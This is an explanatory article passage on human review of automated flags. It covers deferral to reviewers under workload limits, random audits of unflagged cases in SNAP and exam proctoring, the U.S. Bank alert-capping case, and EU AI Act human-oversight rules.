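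Reviewers also differ in ability. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) notes that if one expert outperforms the software and all the other experts, the best policy without workload limits would be to send that expert every case, which is impossible in practice. The proposed method, DeCCaF, models each expert's behaviour, then searches for the set of assignments with the lowest expected cost that keeps everyone within their workload limit.

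The best assignment can give all the easy cases to a reviewer who is slightly worse at them. Suppose an expert makes mistakes in 5% of cases, whether easy or hard, while a junior colleague makes them in 6% of easy cases and 25% of hard ones. They have 100 easy and 100 hard cases to share equally. If the expert takes all the hard cases and the junior colleague takes all the easy ones, they make 11 mistakes between them, compared with about 20 if they split both kinds evenly.

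Such methods need good estimates of each reviewer's error rate, which are hard to get. Twenty planted flags, for example, would be too few to estimate one Duolingo proctor's error rate. A reviewer's error rate also changes during a shift, and *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) cites separate research on deferral methods that account for fatigue.

A bigger problem is that some research on congestion assumes humans are always right, as *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* does explicitly. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but a scheduling method that relied on it would have counted half of Duolingo's planted false flags as real cheating.

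### Sampling the cases nobody flagged

No threshold or queue order can catch an event that leaves no trace in the software's data. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) gives an example from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income Americans buy food. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the program's benefit costs if their payment errors reach 6% of the money they issue. Many are therefore looking for ways to catch errors before paying benefits.

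Chohlas-Wood simulated a system in which a language model reads each application file and flags discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a pay slip. Experienced staff then check the flags. The model can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file would reveal it.

The simulation also tested risk-ordered review, in which a statistical model ranks whole cases and staff search the riskiest for errors. Of the 27 states and other jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% limit, AI flags alone brought 19 below it, risk-ordered review brought 25, and the two combined brought 26.

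In Massachusetts, the simulated reviewers ran out of errors that the AI could detect, but the state was still over the limit. A manager who looked only at the queue would have seen that staff had dealt with every flag and might have concluded that the problem was solved.

Better detection of the visible errors would have helped little. When Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI caught all of them instead of 80%, the number of jurisdictions it brought below 6% rose only from 19 to 21. When he assumed that it could also detect information that applicants had left out, all 27 fell below 6%.

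The true error rates are known only because the federal government requires states to check a random sample of cases every month. State auditors re-examine each file, interview the recipients again and collect new information. Because they choose cases at random, they find errors that no software flagged. The risk model is also trained on their results, so if a state audited only flagged cases, the training data for its next model would leave out the errors the last one missed.

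The simulation is weaker evidence about how well AI review would work, because it used real errors but hypothetical AI flags. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80% of flags would be correct and that checking one would take five minutes, compared with ten minutes for an ordinary check of one part of a case. Under these assumptions, among jurisdictions that reached the target both ways, risk-ordered review alone cost a median of about seven times as much as combining it with AI review. The ratio fell to about 2.8 when he assumed that ordinary checks fixed errors 80% of the time instead of 50%.

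In the simulation, queue order affected cost more than it affected what reviewers could eventually find. AI review alone succeeded in the same number of jurisdictions whichever flags staff opened first. In the combined approach, reviewers who followed the risk ranking throughout and also searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases brought all 27 jurisdictions below the limit. This usually cost more than starting with the AI's flags.

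An exam company could run a similar audit, but rare events require a large sample. In the worked example, 20 of the 9,425 unflagged sessions involved cheating. A random sample of 500 would include none of those 20 about a third of the time, compared with about 3% of the time for a sample of 1,500. If the sample of 500 contained none, the company could still conclude that the true number was probably below about 57, as long as its auditors could recognise cheating.

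The company could sample a larger share of sessions where it expects to find more cheating, as long as it samples some from every group. It might review 300 of the 1,000 sessions just below the threshold and 200 of the other 8,425. Each cheat found in the first group would count as 3.3 in the estimate, and each one found in the second would count as 42.

The company also needs auditors who have more evidence than its ordinary reviewers. The Twente staff watched some cheaters' recordings closely and still cleared them, so an auditor who watches the same video might repeat the mistake. Asking a random sample of candidates to sit a short supervised test could reveal more, though some honest people would do worse the second time.

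### U.S. Bank cut its alerts to fit its staff

U.S. Bank, one of the largest American banks, used a program called SearchSpace to look for money laundering. Investigators reviewed its alerts and filed a suspicious activity report with the government when they found reason to. In 2018, the bank accepted as accurate a U.S. Department of Justice statement of facts that described how the bank had limited the number of alerts to suit the number of investigators.

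One part of SearchSpace scored how unusual each transaction was for the customer. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank had the program produce a fixed number of alerts a month instead of setting a threshold based on risk. It cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. The bank usually explained that investigators should concentrate on a set of 22 rules, called queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. This could have been sensible triage if the bank had not also capped the alerts from the six queries that produced the most.

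For much of the period, the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators. In June 2013, its queries on wire transfers produced alerts for over 57,000 customers, some possibly counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, reports that the queries also would not raise a new alert on an account that had triggered one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the activity. A limited review of three queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that the bank classed as productive.

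The bank had good evidence that it was missing suspicious activity. From at least 2007, its staff had investigators review samples of alerts just below the cut-off, a practice called below-threshold testing. By October 2009, 17 of the 47 items tested that year had led to a suspicious activity report. The compliance officer told a superior that the rate was 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. In November 2011, an employee reported rates of 30% to 80% across the four queries that staff tested.

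These percentages show that the threshold was far too high for the bank's legal duty to report suspicious transactions. They don't measure how much money laundering the bank missed, because a suspicious activity report isn't proof of a crime. If we ignore the harm of mistaken reports, leaving a case unread when it has a 30% chance of leading to a report makes sense only if a report is worth less than about 3.3 times the cost of an investigation. At an 80% chance, the limit falls to 1.25 times the cost.

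Some staff wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most customers identified in the tests would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who had suggested this argument acknowledged that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half had crossed it. According to the agreed facts, the main reason was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank lacked the staff to investigate.

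A new compliance officer ordered an end to the bank's monthly limit on unusual-transaction alerts. In February 2013, the bank replaced the limit with fixed score thresholds, but chose them to keep the number of alerts close to 500 a month, so the workload still determined what investigators saw. The monthly total then ranged from 380 to 610.

The bank later reviewed parts of the period and filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity that it had missed because of suppressed alerts. With reports on activity missed through other failures, such as not monitoring money transfers by non-customers, the total was more than 2,000 late reports on over $700 million. The review covered only part of the period, so the full totals were probably higher.

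The bank agreed to pay $613 million in penalties to several agencies, according to MPR News' *U.S. Bank fined $613M for charges relating to money laundering protections* (2018). Prosecutors also filed criminal charges but agreed to seek their dismissal after two years if the bank improved its compliance. In 2020, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations.

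It can be reasonable to limit a queue to what reviewers can handle. Every operator has to do so in the short run, and an overloaded team may make worse decisions about every alert. U.S. Bank was wrong to conceal its limit and to keep it for years after its own tests had shown the harm. The bank's chief compliance officer discouraged new managers from telling the regulator about the caps, and a colleague described the programme as an effort to use "smoke and mirrors". An operator that has to cap its queue could keep testing below the cut-off and give the results to whoever sets the budget.

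### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

American banking law requires banks to staff their monitoring adequately. The European Union's AI Act will impose broader duties on "high-risk" systems, including some that monitor exams or identify faces.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online version of the law as amended in July 2026, requires providers to enable the people overseeing a high-risk system to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not prevent that bias, since a warning did not protect Skitka's students from it.

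For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance, the law also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows these people to come from the same organisation and to include the person operating the system.

If two people each accepted 21% of the most similar false matches, as Edakoth's volunteers did, and their judgements were independent, both would accept about 4% of them. If everyone was fooled by the same lookalikes, the figure would stay near 21%. Requiring both people to accept a match would also reject more true ones. The volunteers accepted 67% of true matches, so two independent checks would accept about 45%.

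The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police in a crowded street may not have time for two separate checks. But the exception can remove the second check in settings where a wrong match can lead to an arrest.

The law also covers software intended to detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests in educational and vocational training institutions (quoted in Media and Learning, 2026). The wording leaves it unclear whether this includes licensing bodies that set exams but don't teach. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* lists proctoring software that combines face recognition, keystroke analysis and screen monitoring as an example of a high-risk system. Software that monitors corridors and cafeterias for bullying falls outside this category, so a gun-detection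 camera that doesn't identify people probably does too, though other parts of the law might apply.

The Commission's exemption for software that only improves on work a person has already done is questionable. Software can be exempt from the high-risk rules if a human proctor first notices suspicious behaviour and then asks the software to confirm or reject the suspicion. The same program could therefore be high-risk in one exam and exempt in another, depending on whether a proctor reviewed the behaviour before the software did. Starting with a human has an advantage, because the software then examines a group in which cheating is more common, but a proctor who already suspects a student may be especially ready to believe a report that supports the suspicion.

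The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, subject to other laws, and tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. Neither article sets a maximum waiting time or a number of flags per reviewer, or requires random checks of unflagged cases. A regulator might argue that an overworked reviewer lacks the "necessary support", but it would have to judge what workload is too high.

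Most of these duties are not yet in force. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the rules for education and biometrics to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A ban on emotion recognition in education has applied since February 2025, with limited exceptions, so exam software that infers nervousness from a student's face may already be illegal.

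High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, though a separate provision covers systems intended for public authorities. A private college could therefore keep using a proctoring program released in 2027 for years without these duties applying, as long as the vendor doesn't significantly change the program's design.
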